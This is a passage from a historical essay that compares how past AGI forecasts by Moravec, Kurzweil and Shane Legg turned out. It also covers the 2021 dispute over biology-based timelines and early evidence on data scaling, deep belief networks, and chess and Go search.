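Moravec's reply was stronger on perception than on reasoning. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he granted that the hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, with only the concepts missing, but he thought this preposterous for sight and hearing. Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, which alone was enough to overwhelm the computers of the time. He and McCarthy probably disagreed partly because McCarthy was mainly interested in reasoning and Moravec in robots.

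### Kurzweil's version

Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of argument to a much larger audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He based one estimate on a program that located sounds about as well as people do, which needed around 10¹¹ calculations per second. The brain regions that do this contain about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴. Another estimate, based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum, was 10¹⁵. To be safe, Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ for a machine that does what the brain does, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

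Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2010 and $1,000 computers to reach it by about 2020. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by 2029, and he dated the singularity to 2045. The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book when it came out and reposted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). Quiggin identified Moore's Law as the key to Kurzweil's case for machines that would overtake human reasoning.

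But Kurzweil knew that a fast computer would not be intelligent without the right program, and he expected to get the program from the brain. He argued that brain scanners were also improving exponentially, so scientists would understand one brain region after another and engineers would write software that worked the same way. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. This was in effect an answer to the insight-driven view, because if the brain already uses the missing ideas and scanners improve at a predictable rate, the timing of the insights is predictable too.

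Capable software did arrive by the mid-2020s, in the form of language models. Neural networks got their basic unit and some of their early designs from neuroscience, but nobody built language models by scanning brains and copying what the scans showed.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

The table compares the main forecasts with machines that people could buy or build. It treats one floating-point operation as equal to one of Moravec's instructions.

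| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ per second in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Virginia Tech's System X reached 10¹³ in 2003, for about $5 million |
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card passed 10¹³ in 2017, for $699 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ in a $1,000 machine in the 2020s | Nvidia's RTX 4090 card reached about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ in 2022, for $1,599, or roughly $900 in 1998 money |
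| Kurzweil, 2005: 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer by about 2010 | Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ in late 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by about 2020 | Nvidia's RTX 3080 card managed about 0.003 × 10¹⁶ in 2020, for $699 |

Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast held up very well. Gwern (2026) calls it "remarkably accurate" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, written for the interview mentioned above. Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was off by only about a year, but the $1,000 computer he predicted fell short by a factor of more than 200. Part of that shortfall is due to his cautious estimate of the brain's computing power. He also expected growth to keep speeding up, but computing power per dollar improved more slowly after the mid-2000s.

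Moravec's forecast succeeds only if we count graphics cards, though. These perform thousands of simple calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks but not every program. A good desktop processor of the early 2020s does something like a million MIPS, about a hundredth of what he forecast. Counting graphics cards is fair, because Moravec himself had pointed out that a general-purpose machine may need ten or more times the resources of a specialised one. But neither he nor Kurzweil could have told from his curve that the chips would come from video games.

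### Training, data and robots

Training a neural network takes far more computing than using it to answer a question. Moravec's date was for a machine that could run a mind, but he also considered the computing needed to produce one, which critics often say he forgot. He wrote that factories would train robots on supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and copy the results into all of them. If each robot's computer ran at 10¹⁴ operations per second, the supercomputer would run at 10¹⁷ and do about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Moravec's factory computer would have been about right for the early 2020s, when the largest training runs passed 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

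Moravec misjudged how much people would spend on computers for AI. In the same 1998 paper, he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when real humans were plentiful and cheap, and he concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. But later in the paper he explained that a trained program can be copied. If a million customers use the result, a $20 million training run costs $20 per customer. Moravec could have predicted from this that companies would build giant computers to train AI, but he didn't.

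Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil projected the growth of training data. Moravec knew that learning programs needed examples, and he described how Carnegie Mellon University had collected hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. He also observed that at 1 MIPS the best vision programs were hand-made, while at 100 MIPS learning programs did better because they had too many settings for a person to adjust. But his calculation did not address where enough examples to train a general intelligence would come from. The Web turned out to be the main source, and without it language models would probably have arrived later, even with the same chips.

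Moravec was even further from predicting which programs would use the computing power. He expected engineers to build advanced AI from modules, each written for a particular ability, and to program its motives too. Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, and Moravec, like most people, did not take them seriously. According to Huxiu, he told his interviewer that they had looked to him like a cargo cult, in which people build bamboo control towers and hope that aeroplanes will land. This is almost the same as Yudkowsky's objection to copying birds' feathers. Moravec got the date about right even though he dismissed neural networks for the same reason others did.

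Moravec's timetable for robots, his own field, slipped badly. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make possible robots with the senses and movements of a reptile. Personal computers did pass 1,000 MIPS around 2000, but no robot of that time could move around like a lizard. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 *Wired* article, reported that Moravec expected versatile robots by 2010 and human-level ones by 2040. According to Huxiu, Moravec considers his current robot vacuum cleaner the first that does what he hoped for in the 1980s. AI-powered robots still have trouble untangling cables and chopping vegetables, according to The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era*. International Business Times reported in *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026) that Wang Xingxing, the founder of the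 Chinese robot maker Unitree, thought truly versatile humanoid robots could still be five to ten years away if development went slowly.

Moravec did foresee that robotics would be harder than reasoning. He compared growing computer power to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was rising past chess and theorem proving, with movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Conversation has been automated well before hand-eye coordination, so his order was partly right. The reptile forecast is a more serious miss, because the hardware arrived on time without the predicted ability. At least in robotics, computing power alone was not enough.

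### The dispute of 2021

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published in December 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the whole method of forecasting AGI from comparisons with biology. His immediate target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Yudkowsky treated Moravec as the first in a line of people who had used the same method.

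He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts. That comparison is worthless because computers use energy very differently from brains. They also use calculations very differently, so he thought Moravec's comparison was equally worthless. How much computing an AGI needs depends on what its designers know. With a deep understanding they might manage on a modest machine, and with hardly any they might need an astronomically large one. The brain's figure is just one point in that range, so there is no special reason to expect AGI in the year computers reach it.

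The argument succeeds against anyone who treats matching hardware as enough. It is a much weaker reason to ignore hardware altogether, because letting a program do more calculations had often made it cleverer, whereas giving it more electricity never has. More calculations had helped in chess and in Moravec's examples from computer vision, and by 2021 they had helped in neural networks as well.

Carl Shulman, who had worked with Yudkowsky on the institute's 2010 paper, made a broader version of this reply. AI progress depends on computing power, researchers' work and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Shulman thought that, on plausible estimates, hardware accounted for more of the progress, so forecasters should give it the most attention. He accepted that AI was years behind Moravec's schedule, but pointed out that the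 boom had come when computing power was in roughly the right range.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, was not convinced. She argued that a constant number of researchers can still produce better and better algorithms, and doubted that any amount of computing would turn a 1960s chatbot program into GPT-3. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI alignment, gave figures from chess that help explain the disagreement. To win the 1995 computer championship, modern software would have needed about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, while modern hardware would have made the winner's computing more than a thousand times cheaper. Hardware matters far more by that measure, but software matters more if the aim is to play at the standard of 2015, because the old programs cannot reach that standard on any practical machine. In the discussion, Mark Xu suggested that a new algorithm mainly extends the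 range over which extra computing keeps helping. That fits the history of neural networks quite well, and Yudkowsky still has a good point, since somebody has to find the next algorithm before the old one stops improving.

The participants also argued about what Moravec had predicted. Yudkowsky's post is partly an imaginary dialogue. In its opening, which MIRI (2021) also published, Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". If he had predicted that, he would have been wrong. The blog Astral Codex Ten repeated the claim in February 2022, according to *Hans Moravec*, an index to the blog.

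Christiano thought this a misreading and quoted its apparent source, a sentence in *Mind Children* where Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have the power of a brain by 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Christiano took him to expect that AI would transform the world somewhere between those dates, with wide margins. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his own AI forecasts, skimmed the book and found a prediction of "human equivalence" in forty years (2028), which he took to refer to the computing power of a personal computer, and of machines surpassing people in every important way within fifty (2038). Gwern read the 1998 paper more cautiously still. He thought Moravec was predicting only when the hardware would be cheap, and that research could start in earnest only then.

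Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised a failing forecast between 1988 and 1998. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power did grow about tenfold between 1976 and 1988, and tenfold again by 1998. But his 1988 book already has the later dates, so a revision after 1988 can't explain them. Moravec did not predict AGI for 2010. But Gwern, in defending him, makes him seem too cautious. Moravec told *Wired* that robots would be as clever as people by 2040, which is a forecast about more than the price of computers.

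Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky had called the method a failure without naming one that had done better. The main alternative in 1988 was McCarthy's view that AI needed new ideas and that nobody could tell when they would come. That view was honest and could not turn out false, but it gave no reason to expect more progress in the 2020s than in the 1990s or the 2090s. Moravec's calculation gave one, even though he was wrong about what kind of program would run on the machines.

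## Shane Legg's forecast from computing power and algorithms

Moravec expected engineers to program his fast machines one ability at a time. Shane Legg predicted roughly human-level AGI for about 2025, in large part because of faster computers. His emphasis on computing power is somewhat surprising, because he came to AGI through pure theory and might have shared Yudkowsky's hope of designing it from a theory. In June 2008 he finished a doctorate in Switzerland on the mathematics of perfectly intelligent agents, which no real computer could run.

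### An ideal agent that no computer can run

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, built on AIXI, an ideal agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined in the late 1990s. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives shorter programs more weight, discards those whose predictions fail, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to the programs that remain. Hutter proved that agents of this kind learn to behave optimally in any environment where a general agent can.

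Legg used the same ideas to define a measure of intelligence. For an agent π, it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts 1/1,024 as much, so an agent gets a high score by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

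The theory assumes infinite computing resources, and Legg admitted that attempts to scale AIXI down had not produced a practical algorithm that mainstream researchers used. He also proved that no program can learn to predict every sequence a computer can generate, and that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity would have to be roughly that complex itself. A rule as short as the one for addition therefore could not learn everything, though a short rule might still learn whatever the real world contains. Legg noted that many of the problems go away if the sequences are restricted to those a computer can generate in limited time.

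In his last chapter, Legg considered building intelligent machines by scaling down a theory such as AIXI, copying the brain, or evolving programs by artificial selection. He wrote that a theoretical breakthrough was "impossible to predict", and he expected evolution to run short of computing power. He was more hopeful about the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of our seeing, planning and talking, because it has the same six layers almost everywhere. In one experiment, researchers had rewired newborn ferrets to swap the inputs to the visual and auditory cortex, and each region learned to handle its new input. Legg took this as evidence that one learning mechanism does many jobs. Yudkowsky's theory of specialised, evolved parts had suggested the opposite.

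Legg's estimate of the brain's computing power was cruder than Moravec's. He multiplied 10¹⁴ synapses by 100 firings a second and got 10¹⁶ operations per second, the same as Kurzweil. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, ran at 10¹⁵. He wrote that if the estimate was a hundred times too low, people would have to wait ten years for a fast enough machine.

Legg gave no date for AGI in that chapter and argued only that nobody could rule it out. He had very likely given one on his blog by the end of 2008, since he reviewed his predictions every year and wrote in late 2009 that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years. But he only put a probability range on the date in 2009, and much of the neuroscience he relied on was new to him that year. Someone weighing the forecasts in 2008 would have had his thesis and a date without a probability range.

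### Why faster computers make algorithms easier to find

Legg agreed with the insight-driven view that the main thing missing was an algorithm. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), posted on 7 December, he concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. But he expected its growth to remain important because faster computers let researchers search through more candidate algorithms and make do with a less efficient one.

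These effects multiply. Suppose researchers can test 1,000 designs a year, and one design in ten million would work on the computers they have. They would need about 10,000 years to find one. If computers become a hundred times faster, researchers can test 100,000 designs a year. Many wasteful designs also become usable, so perhaps one in 100,000 now works, and the expected wait falls to a year. The numbers are invented, and real researchers don't pick designs at random, but the example shows how discovery could speed up by much more than the hardware does.

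This was a better answer to McCarthy than Moravec's. Legg could accept that AI needed new ideas and still have reason to expect them sooner with faster computers. But the argument doesn't give a date, because nobody knew what fraction of designs would work. If none of the designs people thought to try would work at any speed, faster computers wouldn't help.

### The forecast of December 2009

By the time he wrote the post, Legg was working in London with the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. He had plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, and he predicted that the trend would roughly hold for another decade, with the fastest computers reaching about 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020. He expected 10²⁰ before 2030. He also noted that a PC with two good graphics cards could do about 10¹³ FLOPS, and that such cards had made training large deep belief networks about a hundred times faster.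 These are neural networks with many layers, trained one layer at a time to model the data they receive.

The rest of his case came from the brain, which he thought looked like a sensible design for an AGI. He was most confident about reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. Much of it works by correcting predictions. If V(s) is the reward a learner expects from situation s onwards, r is the reward it gets on the next step, and s′ is the situation it reaches, the error is

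δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Suppose the learner expected 5, got nothing yet, but has reached a situation worth 8. With γ at 0.9, the error is 7.2 − 5 = 2.2, so it raises its estimate for the earlier situation by some fraction of 2.2. Legg knew this method, temporal difference learning, from his thesis, where he and Hutter had derived a version that sets the fraction automatically. There was good evidence that the brain uses something similar, and leading experts told him that they would understand the brain's system within ten years.

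Legg was much less confident about the cortex, and suspected that the neuroscientists studying it would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed instead that within ten years, deep belief networks and several related machine learning methods would lead to models powerful enough to perform the cortex's function in an AGI.

Legg still thought 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI to arrive. His expected value, the average of all years weighted by their probabilities, was later, at 2028, because he saw a fair chance of AGI arriving in the 2030s. He put a 90 percent probability on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that when AGI did arrive, sceptics would deny it.

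Carl Shulman, whose arguments about hardware came up in the dispute of 2021, objected in the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He said that most people with similar knowledge did not seem to share Legg's dates, and that Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement before putting 90 percent on an eighteen-year window. Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing together, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and the mind, who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

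Legg was serious about this forecast. Five weeks earlier, he had ended a talk in London with what he called the Halloween Scenario. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), written by an audience member, describes it. By the early 2020s, desktop computers would reach 10¹⁵ FLOPS, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, but there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. Some groups would get promising results and be allowed to use supercomputers a thousand times as fast as a desktop.

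In the same talk, Legg described MC-AIXI, a scaled-down version of Hutter's ideal agent that could already learn noughts and crosses, small mazes and a simple form of Pac-Man. So he had not given up on the theory, though he was not depending on it.

### The curve he gave in 2011

On 31 December 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened. The mean is later than the mode, or most likely year, because a log-normal distribution has a long tail of later dates.

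The two dates are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years and the mean 16. If the logarithm of the waiting time has mean m and standard deviation s, then

mode = exp(m − s²) = 13 and mean = exp(m + s²/2) = 16.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives exp(1.5s²) = 16/13, so s is about 0.37 and m about 2.70. The median is exp(m), or 14.9 years, which falls very close to the start of 2027. Leaving out 5 percent of the probability at each end gives a range of exp(m ± 1.645s), or 8.1 to 27.5 years, which is roughly 2020 to 2040.

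This range is later than the 2018 to 2036 he gave in 2009, probably mostly because he chose the endpoints differently. Because the curve has a long right tail, the shortest range that holds 90 percent of the probability leaves out more probability at the late end than at the early end. On the 2011 curve, that shortest range is about 2019 to 2037. A log-normal with the same mode and mean, counted from the start of 2010, gives about 2018 to 2037, close to his 2009 range.

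In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. On his curve, the chance reaches 90 percent in about 2036. Shulman's complaint about the narrow window therefore looks justified, since Legg allowed for much later dates when asked in a different way.

### What came true

In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first computer to pass 10¹⁸ FLOPS on the standard supercomputer test. The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷. Legg's date was therefore about two years early, and his figure for 2020 was a little over twice the actual one, after a decade in which he had expected roughly a thousandfold increase. His desktop forecast of 10¹⁵ was further off, since even the RTX 4090 graphics card of 2022 reached less than a tenth of that in ordinary arithmetic.

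Legg's guess about a substitute for the cortex turned out well, apart from the particular methods. He expected layered models that learned from data and could generate sequences. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit that description and came within about ten years, but they were transformers, and he had listed deep belief networks and other methods that faded from the leading systems. Still, he had identified the kind of model that would matter, which Moravec and Kurzweil had not.

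At the end of 2011 Legg made a prediction that is easier to check. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* quotes his post *Goodbye 2011, hello 2012*, in which he predicted "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years". He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and to solve simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 there were learned systems for each of these abilities, but no well-known system combined them. The closest early match was Gato, which Legg's company, DeepMind, announced in May 2022, more than two years late. Gato used one network to play video games, describe pictures, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it couldn't process sound.

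Legg's main forecast is still unresolved. By his own account, AGI did not arrive in 2025. The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that in late 2025 he gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. He proposed testing a system on all the typical tasks, then giving teams of people full access to its workings and months to look for weaknesses.

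Hartwich (2026), in *New Zealand ignores the Kiwi who saw the future coming*, is nearly right that Legg had put the odds of AGI by 2028 at 50/50 since 2009 and never moved the date, but the forecast was less constant than this suggests. The 2011 curve gave about a 64 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Ruling out every date before 2026 lowers that to about 36 percent. To reach 50 percent in late 2025, Legg must have become more optimistic about the remaining years, presumably because of what AI could already do, or else "minimal AGI" is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2009.

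### Graphics cards and neuroscience

Legg's most surprising wrong forecast was about the chips that made deep learning practical. In *The Teenies*, a list of forecasts for the 2010s, he predicted that the market for graphics cards would collapse because the cards would become better than consumers needed. Weeks earlier, he had reported how much graphics cards sped up the training of neural networks. He had also explained to a commenter why such chips were a good direction for AI. By his rule, a processor core running at a tenth of the speed uses a hundredth of the power, so a hundred slow cores do ten times the work of one full-speed core for the same energy. His readers protested, and by 15 January 2010 he had decided that ten years probably wasn't long enough for the collapse. But he was still thinking about gamers and did not consider that AI researchers might become important customers.

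Legg's predictions about the AI business in the same list were more accurate. He expected more groups to start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and expected these groups to be increasingly mainstream and well funded. OpenAI began in December 2015. Legg had inside knowledge of the field's plans. He told a reader that he and a few colleagues were looking for funding, and he co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

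Legg's bigger error was about neuroscience, because so much of his reasoning in 2009 depended on it. When a reader doubted that brain research could help AGI designers, Legg replied that each fact about the brain was a hint, and that as hints accumulated, the range of designs to search shrank exponentially. Reinforcement learning is the best example in his favor. DeepMind used it to build programs that learned Atari games from the screen and a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Other companies later used it to train language models to follow instructions. But machine-learning researchers had already developed the basic methods by 2009, and brain research mainly gave them reason to think the methods were worth pursuing.

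The transformer, the design that led to today's most general systems, came from work on machine translation. Its inventors didn't need to know how the cortex works, which neuroscientists still can't fully explain. Legg correctly predicted that the cortex would remain a puzzle, but he also expected many groups to be building brain-like AGI by the early 2020s. Instead, the leading groups were training transformers on text from the Web.

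## What the evidence showed by the end of 2008

In December 2008 nobody could check the dates that Legg, Moravec and Kurzweil had predicted, but a diligent reader could find out what more data, faster computers and new ideas had already done in particular fields. Most of the results were in conference papers, and one of the best introductions to them was a free video.

### More text or better methods

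Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research wanted a better grammar checker. Before designing cleverer algorithms, they tried giving the existing ones more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001), the task was to fill a blank in a sentence by choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand. The researchers collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used on this problem.

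They trained four simple learning programs on larger and larger portions of this text. Average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, and it was still rising at a billion words. As the text grew from a million words to a billion, the error rate fell from 3.8 to 1.2 percent on "then" and "than", and from 18.2 to 9.8 percent on "among" and "between".

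More text also changed which method worked best. On very small samples, a vote among three of the programs beat any one of them. Beyond a million words, voting helped little, and on the largest samples it did worse than the best single program. Researchers who compared methods on the usual million words could therefore choose the wrong one for a billion. Banko and Brill suggested that the field should build larger collections of labelled text and spend less effort comparing methods on small ones.

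The quality of the answers still mattered. In another experiment, Banko and Brill started with a million words of correct examples and added new examples whenever ten copies of a program agreed on the answer. Accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" reached 97.2 percent at 100 million words, then fell to 95.9 percent at 500 million as the programs' mistakes accumulated.

Google had meanwhile gone much further with text. A translation program needs a language model to judge which of several possible English sentences sounds most natural. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained such models on up to two trillion tokens, which are roughly words. The models were essentially tables that recorded how often each short run of words occurred. To score "tea" after "a cup of", the program calculates

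count("a cup of tea") / count("a cup of").

If "a cup of tea" never occurs in the training text, the program drops the first word and uses 0.4 × count("cup of tea") / count("cup of") instead, and so on down to single words. The researchers named this method Stupid Backoff. Its scores don't add up to 1, as probabilities must, but it came close to the quality of more refined methods as the amount of text grew. Schwenk (2008), who worked on competing systems, wrote that Google's entries in the official American translation tests had powerfully demonstrated the effect of doubling a language model's size.

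These results were evidence against the view that careful design would beat sheer quantity, but they also showed the limits of quantity. Google's largest table had 300 billion entries, more than GPT-3 has weights, and was built from two trillion tokens, several times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Yet the table could not hold a conversation. It stored "a cup of tea" and "a mug of tea" as unrelated entries, so text about cups added nothing to what it stored about mugs. A reader in 2008 could have concluded that scale was very valuable but still needed a method that could generalise.

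### Hinton's deep networks

Geoffrey Hinton thought he had a way to train networks with many layers, and he presented it at Google on 29 November 2007 in a talk called *The Next Generation of Neural Networks* (Hinton, 2007). According to the announcement, the networks of the 1980s had disappointed people because there was never enough labelled data to train them and because learning was far too slow in networks with many layers. Hinton's remedy was to train one layer at a time on unlabelled data, a method he had published with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh in 2006.

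Each layer learns to reproduce what it is shown. Suppose the data are black-and-white images, where vᵢ is 1 if pixel i is on and hⱼ is 1 if feature detector j is on. Given an image, each detector switches on with a probability that depends on the weighted sum of the pixels. The network then runs backwards from the detectors to produce its own version of the image, and works out the features of that version. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) give the rule for changing the weight between pixel i and detector j as

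Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩recon)

where the angle brackets stand for how often the two are on together, first with real images and then with the network's versions, and ε is a small number. If a pixel and a detector are on together for 60 percent of the real images but only 40 percent of the reconstructions, the weight rises by 0.2ε. The weights settle when the reconstructions resemble the data. The first layer's features then become the data for a second layer, and so on upwards. At the end, ordinary backpropagation adjusts the whole network, which now starts from sensible weights instead of random ones.

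In the strict version of this rule, the network has to go back and forth between pixels and features many times before each change to its weights. Hinton had it do so only once. *Geoffrey Hinton on the next generation of NNets* (glinden, 2007) reports that he told his audience, with a wink, that this made the algorithm 100,000 times faster. Computers that double in speed every eighteen months would take 25 years to provide the same gain. The comparison overstates the practical gain, since hardly anyone would have used the slow version for a large network. Even so, this result from a neural-network researcher was good evidence for the insight-driven view.

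The results were real but modest. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, Hinton and Salakhutdinov's network had an error rate of 1.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the best published support vector machine and 1.6 percent for networks trained from random weights. The network classified 20 more digits correctly than the support vector machine, and chance could explain a good part of such a small lead.

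Hinton's 2007 conference tutorial, *Deep Belief Nets*, also listed an experiment in which Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues added 600,000 distorted copies of digits to the training set and used convolutional networks, which apply the same feature detectors all over the image. With plain backpropagation, these networks reached an error rate of 0.49 percent. Training them layer by layer first lowered it to 0.39 percent, a record. So most of the improvement came from extra data and a suitable design, and a smaller part from Hinton's new training method. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 without layer-by-layer training.

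Hinton's method was more impressive where labels were scarce. One test was to estimate how far faces in pictures were tilted. With 1,000 labelled pictures, a standard statistical method working directly on the pixels had a typical error of 16.3 degrees. When it worked on features that a deep network had learned from 11,000 unlabelled pictures, with some final adjustment, the error fell to 6.4 degrees. With only 500 labels, the error was 7.2 degrees, still less than half of what the pixel method managed with 1,000. This suggested that networks could use the huge quantities of data nobody had labelled.

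Hinton and Salakhutdinov also wrote that it had been obvious since the 1980s that deep networks could compress data very well, given fast enough computers, big enough data sets and good enough starting weights. "All three conditions are now satisfied," they added. This bears directly on the dispute about compute because, on their account, their new way of setting the starting weights would not have worked without the computers and the data. They tested a network that compressed each of 804,414 news stories into ten numbers. They found related stories more accurately with these codes than with a well-known older method.

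Neural networks had also made some progress on language. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, published in 2003 by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal, describes a network that learned a list of numbers for each word. Words with similar uses got similar numbers, so the network could apply what it learned about cups to mugs, which Google's tables could not do. On 14 million words of news, it predicted the next word somewhat better than the best tables trained on the same text, but training took three weeks on 40 processors.

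By 2006, several groups had tried using graphics chips to speed this up. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung (2004) ran a trained text-detection network about 20 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard (2005) trained a small network about three times faster. A year later, Simard and two other colleagues at Microsoft got speed-ups of three to four times with convolutional networks. These gains were useful but not spectacular, and the speed-ups of nearly a hundred times that excited Legg came out in 2009. Still, a reader in 2008 could have noticed that neural networks ran well on a kind of chip whose development gamers were already funding.

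Most machine-learning researchers still preferred other methods, and Hinton told his 2007 audience that support vector machines had worked better in the 1990s. Those machines are kernel methods, which compare each new case with stored examples. Their training always finds the best solution of its kind, while a network's training could stop at a worse one. Other researchers preferred probabilistic models like Pearl's, whose assumptions they could state and check. The networks' best results were on narrow tasks such as reading digits, with small images and ten possible answers. They did worse than other methods on photographs. In 2007 a network from Yann LeCun's group correctly classified 54 percent of the pictures in Caltech-101, a collection with 101 kinds of object, while a support vector machine using hand-designed image features had reached about 65 percent the year before. Someone who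 deferred to the specialists would have thought neural networks fairly unlikely to succeed.

### Chess, Go and driverless cars

In chess, the relation between computing power and ability was visible long before Deep Blue. Around 1980 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his program Belle against one another, each looking one half-move further ahead than the last. The ratings rose by roughly 200 points for each extra half-move, with smaller gains at the greatest depths. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score

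1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76

of the available points. Looking one half-move further means examining about six times as many positions, which takes about 2.6 doublings of speed, so each doubling was worth around 77 points.

A forecaster could have used this figure to predict how chess programs would improve. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and had a rating of about 2,250 in 1983. Deep Blue examined 200 million a second in 1997, which is 10.3 doublings more. Adding 77 points for each doubling gives a rating of about 3,040. Deep Blue only narrowly beat Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800, so 77 points per doubling was too high, as the shrinking gains at greater depths had suggested. Still, someone using it in the early 1980s would have expected a world-champion program before the end of the century. Deep Blue's strength didn't come only from faster hardware, because its makers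 also gave it about 8,000 features for judging a position, but nobody had to understand how grandmasters think.

For a long time, Go made chess look like a special case. A Go player often has more than 200 possible moves, and nobody could write a good rule for judging an unfinished game. Programmers spent years adding human knowledge about patterns and tactics, but the programs remained weak no matter how fast the computer was.

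In 2006 Rémi Coulom in France and two Hungarian researchers, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published closely related methods that got round this. A program judges a move by playing the rest of the game at random many times and counting how often it wins. It then has to decide which moves deserve more trials. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's version it picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

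where N is the number of games tried so far, n is how many of them began with this move, w is how many of those it won, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that have had few trials. Suppose c is 0.5 and the program has played 100 games. One move won 48 games out of 80, so its value is 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72. Another won 10 out of 20, so its value is 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, and the program tries this one next although it has done worse so far. The program applies the same rule to the replies, and to the replies to those, so it gradually concentrates on the lines of play that matter.

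With this method, Go programs improved when they got more computing power. Sylvain Gelly and David Silver reported in 2007 that their program MoGo, trying 3,000 random games per move, won 69 percent of its games on a small board against GNU Go, which was full of hand-written knowledge. With 10,000 random games per move, MoGo won 82 percent. In August 2008 MoGo ran on 800 processors of a Dutch supercomputer and beat a professional, Kim MyungWan, on the full board. It had a nine-stone head start, so it was still far from professional strength. In December Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat another professional with a seven-stone head start.

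Both sides could cite computer Go as evidence. Faster computers had not helped Go programs much until someone found a new idea. But the idea was short and contained almost no knowledge of Go, and once people had it, much of the further progress came from more compute. Legg believed something similar about AGI, and Go was the most recent good example available in 2008.

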